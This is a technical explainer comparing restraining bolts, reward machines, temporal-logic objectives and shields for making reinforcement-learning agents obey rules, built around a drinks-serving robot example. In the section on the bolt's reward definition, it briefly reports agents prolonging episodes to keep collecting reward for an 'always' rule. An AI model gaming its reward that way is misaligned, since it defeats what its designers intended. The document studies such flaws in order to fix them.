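# Restraining bolts, reward machines and safety shields: how they compare as ways to make a learning agent follow rules

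## What a restraining bolt is and how an agent learns with one

A restraining bolt is a set of rules, each with a reward attached, that an outside authority adds to a learning agent. The agent still learns its own task by trial and error, but the bolt gives it an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies one of the rules, so it also learns to follow them. Other methods with the same aim include reward machines and temporal-logic objectives, which also put the rule into what the agent learns from, and shields and action masks, which remove forbidden actions from the agent's choices.

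Giuseppe De Giacomo, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford and Sapienza University of Rome, proposed the restraining bolt in 2018 with Luca Iocchi, Marco Favorito and Fabio Patrizi of Sapienza. The name comes from Star Wars, where an owner fits a droid with a restraining bolt to keep it from doing anything unwanted.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot's inputs are its own position and the locations of the drinks, snacks and people. It earns a reward for each delivery. It can't tell one guest from another and keeps no record of who has had what, so on its own it learns to carry any item to any person by the shortest path. The host doesn't want it to give alcohol to minors.

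This robot uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), written $\langle S, A, Tr, R\rangle$. Here $S$ is the set of states (the robot's position and the places of items and people), $A$ the set of actions (moving, grasping, delivering), $Tr$ the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and $R$ the reward. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy assigns actions to states, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent knows $S$ and $A$ but has to discover $Tr$ and $R$ by acting. The problem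 is manageable because an MDP with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state.

### From a rule to an automaton

A rule like the host's concerns a whole evening, so it needs a language for sequences of events. The bolt uses LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, which De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out in 2013. Its formulas combine true-or-false facts about the world, called fluents, with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). Take two fluents: *alcohol*, true when the robot has just handed over an alcoholic drink, and *minor*, true when the guest in front of the robot is under age. The host's rule is then

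$$\Box\,\neg(\textit{alcohol} \wedge \textit{minor}).$$

The meaning of a formula can depend on whether the sequence is finite. Over an endless sequence, "always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring forever, but over a finite sequence it means only that φ holds at the last step, as Cipollone (2020) points out in *Symbol Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning agents for non-Markovian rewards*. Bolts can also use LDLf, an extension that adds regular expressions and suits rules about patterns of events.

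Every such formula has a deterministic finite automaton that tracks it. At each step, the automaton reads the fluents and moves from its current state $q$ to the next by a fixed function $\delta$. It is in an accepting state exactly when the sequence so far satisfies the formula. The host's rule needs only two states, "kept" and "broken", and the automaton can never leave "broken". A rule that each guest gets exactly one drink and one snack needs more states, because the automaton has to record what each guest has had.

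In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. A bound that grows like $2^{2^n}$ is 256 at $n=3$, 65,536 at $n=4$, and more than four billion at $n=5$. Many useful rules produce automata far smaller than this, but even a short formula can produce a large one.

### The definition and the method

De Giacomo and colleagues start from two separate objects. The agent is an MDP, $M_{ag} = \langle S, A, Tr_{ag}, R_{ag}\rangle$. The bolt has two parts, a set of fluents and a list of rules with their rewards:

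$$(\varphi_1, r_1),\ \dots,\ (\varphi_m, r_m).$$

Each $\varphi_i$ is a formula over the fluents, and $r_i$ is what the agent earns for satisfying it.

The fluents are not among the agent's features. The agent's sensors map the state of the world to an agent state $s$, and the bolt's sensors map the same world state to a fluent configuration $\ell$. At the party, $s$ holds positions, while $\ell$ holds the guests' identities, their ages and what they have received (the authors suggest a commercial face-recognition service as the bolt's sensor). Nobody specifies how $s$ and $\ell$ relate. They are connected because both describe the same world. The bolt needs no model of the world and no access to the agent's internals. Whoever sets the bolt's rewards needs to know only the rough size of the agent's original rewards, so that the added rewards are neither negligible nor overwhelming.

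De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, reduce the method to a two-part recipe: compile each formula into its smallest automaton, then run ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger state. Each time step of the learning goes like this:

1. The agent acts, and the world changes.
2. The agent's sensors produce the new state $s'$, and the bolt's sensors produce the new fluents $\ell'$.
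3. The bolt advances each automaton, $q_i' = \delta_i(q_i, \ell')$.
4. The bolt sends the agent the new automaton states and the reward they have earned. It keeps the fluents to itself.
5. The agent updates its estimate of how good its action was in the situation $(q_1,\dots,q_m,s)$, and chooses again.

So the agent learns on the product of its own states and the automaton states. With the two-state party rule, an agent with 100 states of its own has 200 combined states to learn about. It needs the automaton states because the right action may depend on how far a rule has progressed. For example, a guest who already has a drink should not get another, but the robot's own features don't show whether the guest has one. The agent needs one extra input for this, which can be a single integer. Any bolt can use that input, and the same bolt can work with quite different agents.

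The reward for a step is the sum of what the agent's own task pays and what the satisfied formulas pay:

$$R'' = R_{ag}(s,a,s') + r_1\,\mathbf{1}[q_1' \in F_1] + \dots + r_m\,\mathbf{1}[q_m' \in F_m].$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of accepting states of automaton $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Read literally, this definition gives the agent $r_i$ at every step at which the formula holds. An "always" rule holds from the start until someone breaks it, so the agent receives $r_i$ just for letting time pass. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, observed agents prolonging their episodes for this reason. The 2019 design partly addresses this with a fluent, *Done*, that becomes true when the episode ends. With the formula $\Diamond\textit{Done} \wedge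 \Box\neg(\textit{alcohol}\wedge\textit{minor})$, the bolt gives the reward once, at the end of an evening without a violation.

According to the main theorem of the 2019 paper, learning with a bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on an MDP with states $Q_1\times\dots\times Q_m\times S$, where $Q_i$ is the set of states of automaton $i$. An optimal policy for that MDP is also optimal for the agent with its bolt, even compared with policies that can use the agent's entire history of observations. If the theorem holds, standard algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa work unmodified, and an agent that never sees a guest's age can still learn the best possible policy for a rule about age.

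### What the theorem needs

The proof begins with a bigger MDP whose states are triples $(q, s, \ell)$, fluents included. (From here on $q$ stands for all the automaton states together.) The agent can't see $\ell$, so the proof has to establish that the value of a triple, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, doesn't depend on $\ell$. It expands the value with the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

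$$v(q,s,\ell) = \sum_{q',s',\ell'} P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,\ell,a)\,\bigl[R''(q,s,a,q',s') + \gamma\, v(q',s',\ell')\bigr].$$

De Giacomo and colleagues then conclude that the old fluents $\ell$ are unnecessary, because $q'$ follows from $q$ and the new fluents $\ell'$. They therefore replace $P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,\ell,a)$ with $P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,a)$.

The premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Split the probability into its two parts:

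$$P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,\ell,a) = P(s',\ell' \mid s,\ell,a)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,q'=\delta(q,\ell')\,].$$

The factor that moves the world still depends on the old fluents, although the factor that moves the automaton does not. To drop them, one has to assume that, given $q$, $s$ and $a$, they add nothing to the prediction of $q'$ and $s'$. This is slightly weaker than assuming they add nothing to the prediction of anything that comes next, and it is enough because all later rewards depend on $q'$ and $s'$.

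One can check this for a given problem by holding the agent's state, the automaton state and the action fixed, and replacing the old fluents with any others that could occur with those three. If the probabilities of the next $(q', s')$ change, the theorem's proof does not cover the problem.

The condition can be tested on a party with two guests, an adult and a child, each in one of two chairs. The robot stands at the left chair with a beer, the automaton is in "kept", and the action is "deliver". In the first case, the child always has the right chair. The robot's position then determines the guest's age, so only one value of *minor* can occur with this state, and the condition holds because there is no other value to swap in. The robot learns to take beer only to the left chair, without any concept of age.

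Now suppose a coin toss decides the seating each evening. The robot's state, the automaton state and the action are the same as before, but delivery is certain to send the automaton to "broken" if *minor* is true and certain to leave it in "kept" if *minor* is false, so the condition fails.

Some made-up rewards illustrate the loss. Suppose the robot has one beer to deliver, it receives a reward of 1 for delivering it, the bolt adds $r$ at the end of an evening without a violation, and discounting is negligible. With fixed seats the robot can earn $1+r$. With random seats it averages $1+r/2$ if it delivers to either chair, and earns $r$ if it keeps the beer. If $r$ is below 2, it does best by delivering to either chair, which breaks the rule on half of all evenings. If $r$ is above 2, it does best by keeping the beer.

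One could attribute this simply to the robot's poor sensors, since no policy available to it would do better. De Giacomo (2018) argues roughly this in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, the slides of a talk. He writes that no relationship ("None!") must hold between the agent's features and the bolt's, because the agent will comply as far as it can anyway. He also concedes that an agent able to see the fluents might learn a different policy.

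A small change to the party shows why this answer isn't enough. Each evening now starts with one step in which the robot is still docked and can't move, and its own sensors detect a booster cushion on the child's chair. Then the guests sit down and hide the cushion. A policy with memory goes to the other chair and earns $1+r$ every time. A policy that uses only the present $(q,s)$ no longer has that information, and earns at most the larger of $r$ and $1+r/2$. When $r=2$, the policy with memory earns 3 and the other earns at most 2. All the assumptions stated in the 2019 paper hold here (the fluent set may grow as needed, so the seating can be a fluent), and the paper's definition of the problem allows policies with memory. Yet no policy on the product is optimal. The theorem is therefore too strong as stated, but it is correct with the independence condition added. The "None!" in the slides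 is defensible for policies with memory, which are the kind the slides cover. Moving to policies without memory requires a relationship between the two sets of features.

Cipollone comes close to this point in a thesis that De Giacomo supervised. He restates the theorem as the claim that, given the automaton states and the agent's state, the reward doesn't depend on the fluents. He adds that a formal proof would have to show the same for the values. A proof does need to show this, because the reward's independence holds by construction and doesn't imply that the values are independent too. A value also depends on the automaton's next state. In the same chapter, Cipollone explains why learning goes badly when observations omit something needed for prediction, using the example of a chess player who sees only half the board.

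The closest match to the assumption missing from the 2019 proof is in work on reward machines, finite-state machines that read events and output the agent's reward. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) calls a reward machine "perfect" if adding its state to the observation makes a partly visible environment Markovian. The best policy based on the observation and machine state is then optimal overall. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the current observation, machine state and action must be enough to predict the next observation and reward. Replacing the machine state with the bolt's automaton state gives very nearly the missing assumption.

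Several later versions of the bolt are designed in a way that meets the condition, though that may not have been the aim. Neufeld and colleagues compute the fluents from the agent's own state, and *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) computes them from the state and the action. Nothing is then hidden from the agent, but the two sets of features are no longer separate. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (2023), by Varricchione, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, lets the policy depend on the fluents as well as the agent's state. The paper describes a mask that would stop the robot from serving the wrong guest at all.

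A bolt designer can also fix a particular case without new theory. For the reseated party, the designer can add the formula "at the latest step, the child is in the left chair" with a reward of zero. The robot can then tell who is sitting where from the state of the formula's two-state automaton. The drawback is that the robot now receives information that was previously available only to the bolt.

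### The experiments

The 2019 and 2020 papers test the bolt in four simulated settings. In the three that the 2019 paper describes in detail, the agents learned with $n$-step Sarsa, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards of the next $n$ steps (here 100). The discount factor was 0.999 and the exploration rate 0.2, so roughly one action in five was random. To speed up learning, the bolt gave part of a formula's reward early, as the automaton moved closer to acceptance. An episode ended when the agent satisfied the formula, when it could no longer do so, or after a maximum number of actions.

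| Setting | Agent | Rule | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks | Moves and fires | Clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes | Columns cleared in order |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks | Moves only | The same | 1 hour | Columns cleared in order |
| Sapientino | Moves in any direction | Visit two cells of each colour, colours in a set order | 3 minutes | 14 |
| Sapientino | Drives and turns | Visit all three cells of each colour, colours in a set order | 1 hour | 21 |
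| Cocktail Party | Serving robot | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol to minors | 3 minutes | 4 |
| Minecraft-like grid | Moves in any direction | Ten tasks, no misuse of tools or resources | 5 minutes | 10 tasks |
| Minecraft-like grid | Drives and turns | The same | 15 minutes | 10 tasks |

In the video game Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent's features were the position of the paddle and the position and direction of the ball; only the bolt's features included which bricks remained. Under the same bolt, both agents learned to clear the wall in the required order, but with different policies. Sapientino is a children's game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5×7 grid and beeps to announce each visit. There are seven colours with three cells each, which give the full scores of 14 and 21. The robot's features were its position and heading,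 and the bolt's were the colour of the cell and whether the robot had just beeped. Cocktail Party had two guests, so a score of 4 means that each received one drink and one snack. After about a minute, the robot settled on a policy that kept the rules. The Minecraft tasks required the agent to fetch resources and use tools in sequence, and it was forbidden to try to fetch or use something when nothing suitable was nearby.

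Cocktail Party passes the independence check because the guests sat at tables in known, fixed positions and the automaton recorded what each had received. Sapientino also passes if the board stays the same from one episode to the next, because position then determines colour. Breakout fails because whether the ball bounces depends on whether a brick is still there, and neither the agent's features nor the count of finished columns shows this for a half-cleared column. The Breakout agents still learned the rule, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, so the evidence that they can learn it comes from the experiment.

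These experiments show that the method can work, but little more. De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that training would always find a policy that kept the rules, so the training times are weak evidence of how reliably or quickly an agent learns. The scores come from the best policy found so far, run without random exploration. They do not include how often the agents broke the rules while learning, which was presumably often, since the agents acted at random one time in five. De Giacomo and colleagues claim no guarantee that an agent will keep the rules, during training or after it. They did not run any other method on the same tasks, or test an agent that could see all the fluents, which would have measured how much separating the features hurts performance. All the reported learning took place in simulators, and no experiment moved the guests.

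## Reward machines and temporal-logic objectives: other ways to learn from a rule

Under a restraining bolt, the authority that wrote the rules keeps the rule automaton, and the agent receives only the automaton's current state and the reward. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith instead wrote reward functions as finite-state machines, called reward machines, and gave the agent the whole machine so that it could learn faster. Since somebody has to program an agent's reward function, they saw little reason to hide it from the agent.

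### How a reward machine works

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r\rangle$. $U$ is a finite set of machine states, $u_0$ is the starting state, and $F$ is a set of terminal states that end the episode. After each step, a labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ turns what the agent has just done into a set of events. The function $\delta_u$ determines the next machine state from the current one and these events. The function $\delta_r$ gives the reward for the step, which can depend on the machine state and on $s$, $a$ and $s'$.

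Their running example is an office building laid out as a grid, where the agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The machine starts in $u_0$ (no coffee) and moves to $u_1$ when the agent reaches the coffee. From $u_1$, reaching the office ends the episode with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward.

The agent could learn on the product of $S$ and $U$, as an agent with a bolt does, but it can learn more from each step if it knows the machine. Say the agent wanders into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that the office is not a place to get coffee. An agent that knows the machine can also work out that the same step from $u_1$ would have earned a reward of 1. After every real step, a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) gives the learner one experience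 for each machine state, not just the current one. Each experience combines the real $s$, $a$ and $s'$ with the reward and next machine state that would have followed from that machine state. The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), follows the same idea with a separate value function for each machine state. When the values fit in a table, QRM and CRM make identical updates, and both converge to an optimal policy provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

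The machine can also be used to calculate early rewards automatically, which is known as reward shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose the next event, and calculate the value $v(u)$ of each machine state. They then set $\Phi(u) = -v(u)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(u')-\Phi(u)$ to the reward for each step. Over an episode, these extra terms add up to the same discounted total for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. For the coffee machine with $\gamma=0.9$, the agent receives 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. Stepping on a decoration from $u_0$ now gives 0.9 at once. Every policy receives the same 0.9 in total, so this is still a bad choice in the long run, but a half-trained agent might find it attractive.

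The benefit of CRM was clearest on a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as often as possible, with a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, agents using CRM completed about 9 laps on average over 20 runs. A hierarchical method, which learns a separate sub-policy for each transition of the machine, reached about 6, because its robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot. The standard algorithm that both methods build on, when trained on the plain product, was no better than random after 30 million steps. On another task, which gave a reward only at the end of a chain of five checkpoints, the hierarchical method did best and CRM was unreliable. CRM helps most when an agent pursuing one stage of a task happens to do something useful for another. It also needs more computation. One office task took 11.9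 seconds with CRM and 2.5 without it. The office agents' scores were average rewards per step, so they don't show how many decorations the agents broke while learning.

### The party bolt as a reward machine

The host's rule from the party example translates directly into a reward machine. Take the version that pays $r$ once, at the end of an evening without a violation: $\Diamond\textit{Done} \wedge \Box\neg(\textit{alcohol}\wedge\textit{minor})$. The machine needs three states:

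| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Neither a violation nor *Done* | Kept | $R_{ag}$ |
| Kept | Alcohol to a minor | Broken | $R_{ag}$ |
| Kept | *Done*, with no violation | Finished | $R_{ag}+r$ |
| Broken | Anything | Broken | $R_{ag}$ |

The robot's own reward $R_{ag}$ appears in every row because the bolt adds to it. Unlike in the coffee machine, "broken" can't be a terminal state here, because the robot still earns rewards for deliveries after a violation. A robot learning on the product with this machine has the same combined states and rewards as a robot with the bolt.

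*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives a general way to translate a list of formulas with rewards into a reward machine. As with a restraining bolt, the machine tracks all the formulas' automata at once and adds up the rewards of the satisfied formulas. If the automata have $m_1,\dots,m_n$ states, the machine needs at most $m_1\times\dots\times m_n$ states. The formulas can be written in LTLf, LDLf, regular expressions, or a version of temporal logic about the past, with operators such as "since". For LTL over endless sequences, the translation covers only "safe" formulas, which a finite sequence of events can violate, and "co-safe" formulas, which a finite sequence can satisfy.

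In 2020, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues gave a translation in the other direction in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*. They show that LDLf formulas with rewards can reproduce any reward machine whose outputs are plain numbers. The choice between formulas and machines is therefore one of convenience, but their sizes can differ greatly. For one family of rules they describe, the formula's length grows like $n^2$ while even the smallest machine grows like $2^{2^n}$.

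The same paper merges the automata of several rules into one machine and reduces it to the fewest states that produce the same rewards. In its most favourable example, each of $n$ formulas gives a reward for what is true at a different step. Each separate automaton must count steps, and their product has on the order of $n!$ states or more, which is over 3.6 million at $n=10$. The merged machine needs only one counter, so it grows in proportion to $n$. Merging has a drawback for bolts. The previous section described a formula with zero reward whose only purpose was to let the robot know where the child was sitting. Since that formula never affects the reward, the reduction would remove its automaton, and the robot would lose that information.

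### What a bolt withholds

Although the mathematics is the same, reward machines and bolts differ in what the agent knows and in who designs the reward.

| | Reward machine | Restraining bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the events | The agent, through the labelling function | The bolt, through its own sensors |
| What the agent knows | The whole machine | The current automaton states |
| Source of the reward | Usually the machine alone | The agent's own task plus the bolt |
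| Purpose | Faster learning of a specified task | Adding an outside authority's rules |

These differences determine which learning methods a bolt can use. Reward shaping needs only the machine, so the authority can calculate the adjusted rewards and send them to the agent. CRM also needs the events at every step, and the agent has to know how the machine would respond to them from each of its states. An agent with a bolt can't use CRM because it sees neither the events nor the machine.

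Suppose the robot at the party has already broken the rule and now hands the child another beer. With a reward machine, it can work out that this delivery would have brought a penalty of $r$ if the rule had still been intact, so it learns something about the "kept" state from a mistake made in the "broken" state. With a bolt, it receives "broken" again, as it would have after any other action, and learns nothing about the rule.

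The bolt could run the calculation itself and send the agent the next state and reward that would follow from each automaton state. With the host's rule, the robot would then learn after each delivery whether it had just served alcohol to a minor, which is the kind of information the design keeps from it.

Even if the bolt did so, CRM's extra experiences could be misleading. The convergence proof assumes that $s$, $a$ and $s'$ determine the events and that the machine state has no bearing on what happens in the world. This is also why standard reward machines don't need the independence condition from the previous section. Hidden fluents can violate the assumption. For example, a coin toss might decide the seating, and the robot might have two beers and always serve the left chair first. If the rule has been kept after the first beer, the adult is on the left and a second beer there is safe,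 but if it has been broken, the child is on the left. The robot's features are the same in both cases. CRM would copy each experience from "broken" to "kept". If the robot offers the second beer to the left chair equally often in both cases, half the experiences recorded for "kept" will show a violation that could not have happened there.

More recent work on machine-generated rewards still aims at faster learning. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use a quantitative form of LTLf, in which a formula can be satisfied to varying degrees. Their monitors give the agent frequent, graded rewards during a long task, whereas an ordinary true-or-false formula might reward it only at the end.

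### Making the rule an objective or a constraint

Researchers use "LTL-constrained learning" for two different problems. In one, the rule is the whole objective, and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it:

$$\max_\pi\ P_\pi(\varphi).$$

In the other, the agent maximises its ordinary reward while meeting a minimum probability $p$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{ag}\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi(\varphi)\ge p.$$

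A common variant replaces the probability with a limit on expected cost, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t]\le d$, where $C_t$ is a charge for undesirable events at step $t$. A bolt that pays at the end of the evening poses neither problem. With negligible discounting, its agent maximises a weighted sum:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t R_{ag}\Bigr] + r\,P_\pi(\varphi).$$

These objectives lead to different policies in the party with random seating and a single beer. Delivering the beer earns the robot 1 but breaks the rule on half of all evenings, and the bolt's robot switches from always delivering to always keeping the beer when $r$ passes 2. Maximising the probability of following the rule means always keeping the beer. If the rule must hold with probability at least $p=0.9$, the best policy is to deliver at random on one evening in five, which breaks the rule on one evening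 in ten and earns 0.2 on average. No value of $r$ makes the bolt's robot prefer this policy, because at $r=2$ every mixture of delivering and keeping is equally good, and at any other value either always delivering or always keeping is strictly better.

An authority that knows how many violations it can tolerate can therefore write that number directly into a constraint, whereas with a bolt it has to work out how much reward to attach to the rule. The pure probability objective has a different weakness when the seats are fixed. The robot satisfies the rule with certainty whether it gives the beer to the adult or to nobody, so it has no reason to serve anyone.

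A cost limit also differs from a probability limit. An agent that breaks the rule ten times on one evening in a hundred averages 0.1 violations per evening, and so does an agent that breaks it once on one evening in ten. But the probability of an evening with a violation is 1% for the first agent and 10% for the second. Both kinds of limit apply to averages for a finished policy, so a policy can meet them and still break the rule on a particular evening. Neither restricts what the agent does while learning.

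A stricter formulation requires every episode to satisfy the rule, including those during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) applies this requirement to simulated robots, with rules such as regularly visiting a moving charging station. The reward covers only the robot's main task. A separate controller corrects the robot's actions so that the rule can still be satisfied, assuming that the robot can move in any direction up to a known speed and that disturbances stay within a known limit. As with a shield, the guarantee comes from this correction rather than from what the agent has learned.

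### How much experience is enough

Many algorithms for maximising $P_\pi(\varphi)$ over endless sequences still use rewards, including those proposed in 2019 by Hahn and colleagues, Hasanbeig and colleagues, and Bozkurt and colleagues. Such algorithms usually form a product of the environment and an automaton for infinite sequences, then reward the agent for returning to the automaton's accepting states. But discounting favours early visits to these states, even when they put later ones at risk.

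For example, take the rule "always eventually visit the charger", with a reward of 1 per visit. A fast route reaches the charger at every step but carries a 1% risk each time of getting the robot stuck forever. A slow route reaches it at every second step with no risk. On the fast route the robot eventually gets stuck, so it satisfies the rule with probability 0, and the slow route satisfies it with probability 1. The discounted values are

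$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\gamma}\ \text{ for the fast route and }\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\ \text{ for the slow one.}$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, these are about 9.2 and 5.3, so the agent takes the route that is sure to fail. The slow route becomes better only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.99. With a risk of one in a million, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.999999. A designer who doesn't know the risk can't be sure that any particular value of $\gamma$ is high enough.

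*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no algorithm can remove this kind of difficulty. It uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard. An algorithm meets this standard if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it produces a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

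Their argument starts from two environments that look alike. In each, the agent begins in a state $g$ with two actions. One action leads to a good state $h$ with probability $p$, the other leads to a bad state $q$ with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays in $g$. The environments differ only in which action is the good one. Until the agent has left $g$ at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in. To learn "eventually reach $h$" with confidence $1-\delta$, it needs at least

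$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With $\delta=0.1$, this is 161 samples for $p=0.01$ and about 16,000 for $p=0.0001$. Whatever number of samples one fixes in advance, some smaller $p$ makes it insufficient. The rule "never reach $q$" has the same problem, so the result covers simple prohibitions like the host's when they apply forever.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula whose truth can remain undetermined indefinitely. An LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. They also ran several existing algorithms on the two environments, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, and found that the number of samples needed for reliable learning rose steeply as $p$ fell.

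This result doesn't apply to finite episodes if their length has a known limit. It isn't enough for every episode to end eventually. If episodes end when the agent reaches $h$ or $q$, they are certain to end, but the agent faces exactly the same problem. A limit of $H$ steps removes the problem by making rare events matter less. With $p$ at one in a million and $H=100$, even the right action reaches $h$ in only about one episode in 10,000, so a policy that chooses the wrong action is within $\varepsilon=0.01$ of the best. Likewise, for "never reach $q$", a policy that breaks the rule about 100 times in a million episodes can still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

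The bolt experiments limited the number of actions per episode, so their rules were learnable in this sense wherever the independence condition held. Some algorithm therefore has a PAC guarantee for them, but this does not imply that Sarsa, the algorithm used in the experiments, has one. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the number of samples required for fixed-length episodes as roughly proportional to $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the episode length $H$ multiplies the requirement by eight. Adding a rule automaton multiplies the number of states $|S|$, and therefore the requirement, by up to the number of states in the automaton.

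Discounting is another way to get a learning guarantee, but it changes what the agent is learning. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for any chosen margin, there is a number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps always fix the objective's value to within that margin. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, all the reward after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the value. The guarantee also applies to a bolt whose fluents depend only on the agent's own state and action. However, it concerns discounted reward, and the charger example shows that a policy can be optimal for discounted reward and still be certain to break the rule.

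Research since then has mostly worked around the 2021 result. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses long-run average reward instead of discounting. In the charger example, this correctly picks the slow route, which averages one half, over the fast route, which averages zero. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, keeps discounting but redesigns the product and its rewards, and reports faster learning on several LTL tasks. For constrained problems, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first near-optimal sample bounds for rules that require something to keep happening. These bounds apply when the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state, as in a simulator, and the paper leaves multiple constraints to future work.

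Guarantees for LTL in general still depend on knowing something about the environment in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) lists the quantities usually assumed to be known, including the smallest transition probability and the time the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Its own algorithm needs none of these. At each stage, it refines its estimates of the unknown quantities and calculates a cautious policy from them. The policies become optimal in the limit for reaching a goal, and the result extends to LTL because LTL learning reduces to that task. In an unknown environment, though, there is still no number of samples after which a user can be confident that the current policy is close to optimal.

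## What a bolt can ensure during and after learning

At the end of their 2019 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues make no promise that an agent will obey its rules during or after training, because it may be unable to. Nothing restricts which facts a rule mentions or what it demands, so an authority can easily write a rule that the agent has no way to satisfy. Earlier in the paper they are more hopeful, and expect that a policy with enough training will in general satisfy the rules in the real world. But an agent with a bolt may break a rule for four reasons, and longer training removes only one of them.

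| Cause | Example at the party | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | A random action hands the child a beer | Stop exploring |
| Unfinished learning | The robot has met too few children to learn what a violation costs | Train for longer |
| Reward too small | Serving beer pays better than keeping the rule | Raise the reward |
| Impossible rule | The robot must serve a guest it can't reach | Change the rule or the robot |

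Exploration causes violations even after the agent has learned the rule. Suppose the robot stands before the child with a beer, has five possible actions, and picks one at random a fifth of the time, as in the 2019 experiments. It then hands over the beer with probability 0.2/5, or 4%. Over ten such moments in an evening, the chance of at least one violation is about one in three. In the 2019 design the agent learns in a simulator, so these violations involve no real child, but a robot that keeps learning among real guests could give a child a beer.

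Unfinished learning matters most when violations are rare. If one guest in a thousand is a minor, a robot that has served 500 beers has a 61% chance of never having served a minor, in which case it has no evidence that serving beer is risky. For prohibitions that apply forever, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches the same negative result as Yang and colleagues. It attributes this result to such rules not being robust, meaning that a tiny change in one probability can turn a policy that is certain to keep the rule into one that is certain to break it.

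When one formula combines several requirements, a requirement that becomes impossible can also remove the incentive to meet the others. The 2019 party rule combines serving every guest with keeping alcohol from minors. If one guest leaves before being served, the robot can no longer satisfy the formula, so the bolt no longer rewards it for keeping alcohol from minors. Two formulas with separate rewards would avoid this.

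### How large the reward has to be

Suppose the robot serves one guest, who is a minor with probability 0.1, and can't tell which guests are minors. It earns 1 for a beer and 0.8 for a soft drink, and the bolt pays $r$ at the end if the robot has kept the rule. Ignoring discounting, its expected rewards are

$$\text{beer: } 1+0.9r \qquad\qquad \text{soft drink: } 0.8+r.$$

The soft drink is better only if $0.1r>0.2$, or $r>2$. With a smaller $r$, a perfectly trained robot serves beer and breaks the rule one time in ten. In general, $r$ must exceed the agent's gain from the risky action divided by the probability that the action breaks the rule. If only one guest in a thousand is a minor, $r$ must exceed 200.

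De Giacomo and colleagues leave the exact choice of scale outside their paper's scope. Knowing the rough size of the agent's own rewards isn't enough to choose it here, because the necessary $r$ varies a hundredfold with the share of minors even though the drinks are always worth the same. The necessary $r$ also grows with delay. If the bolt's reward comes 500 steps after the drink and the discount factor is 0.999, it is worth only 61% as much when the robot chooses, so $r$ has to exceed 3.3 instead of 2.

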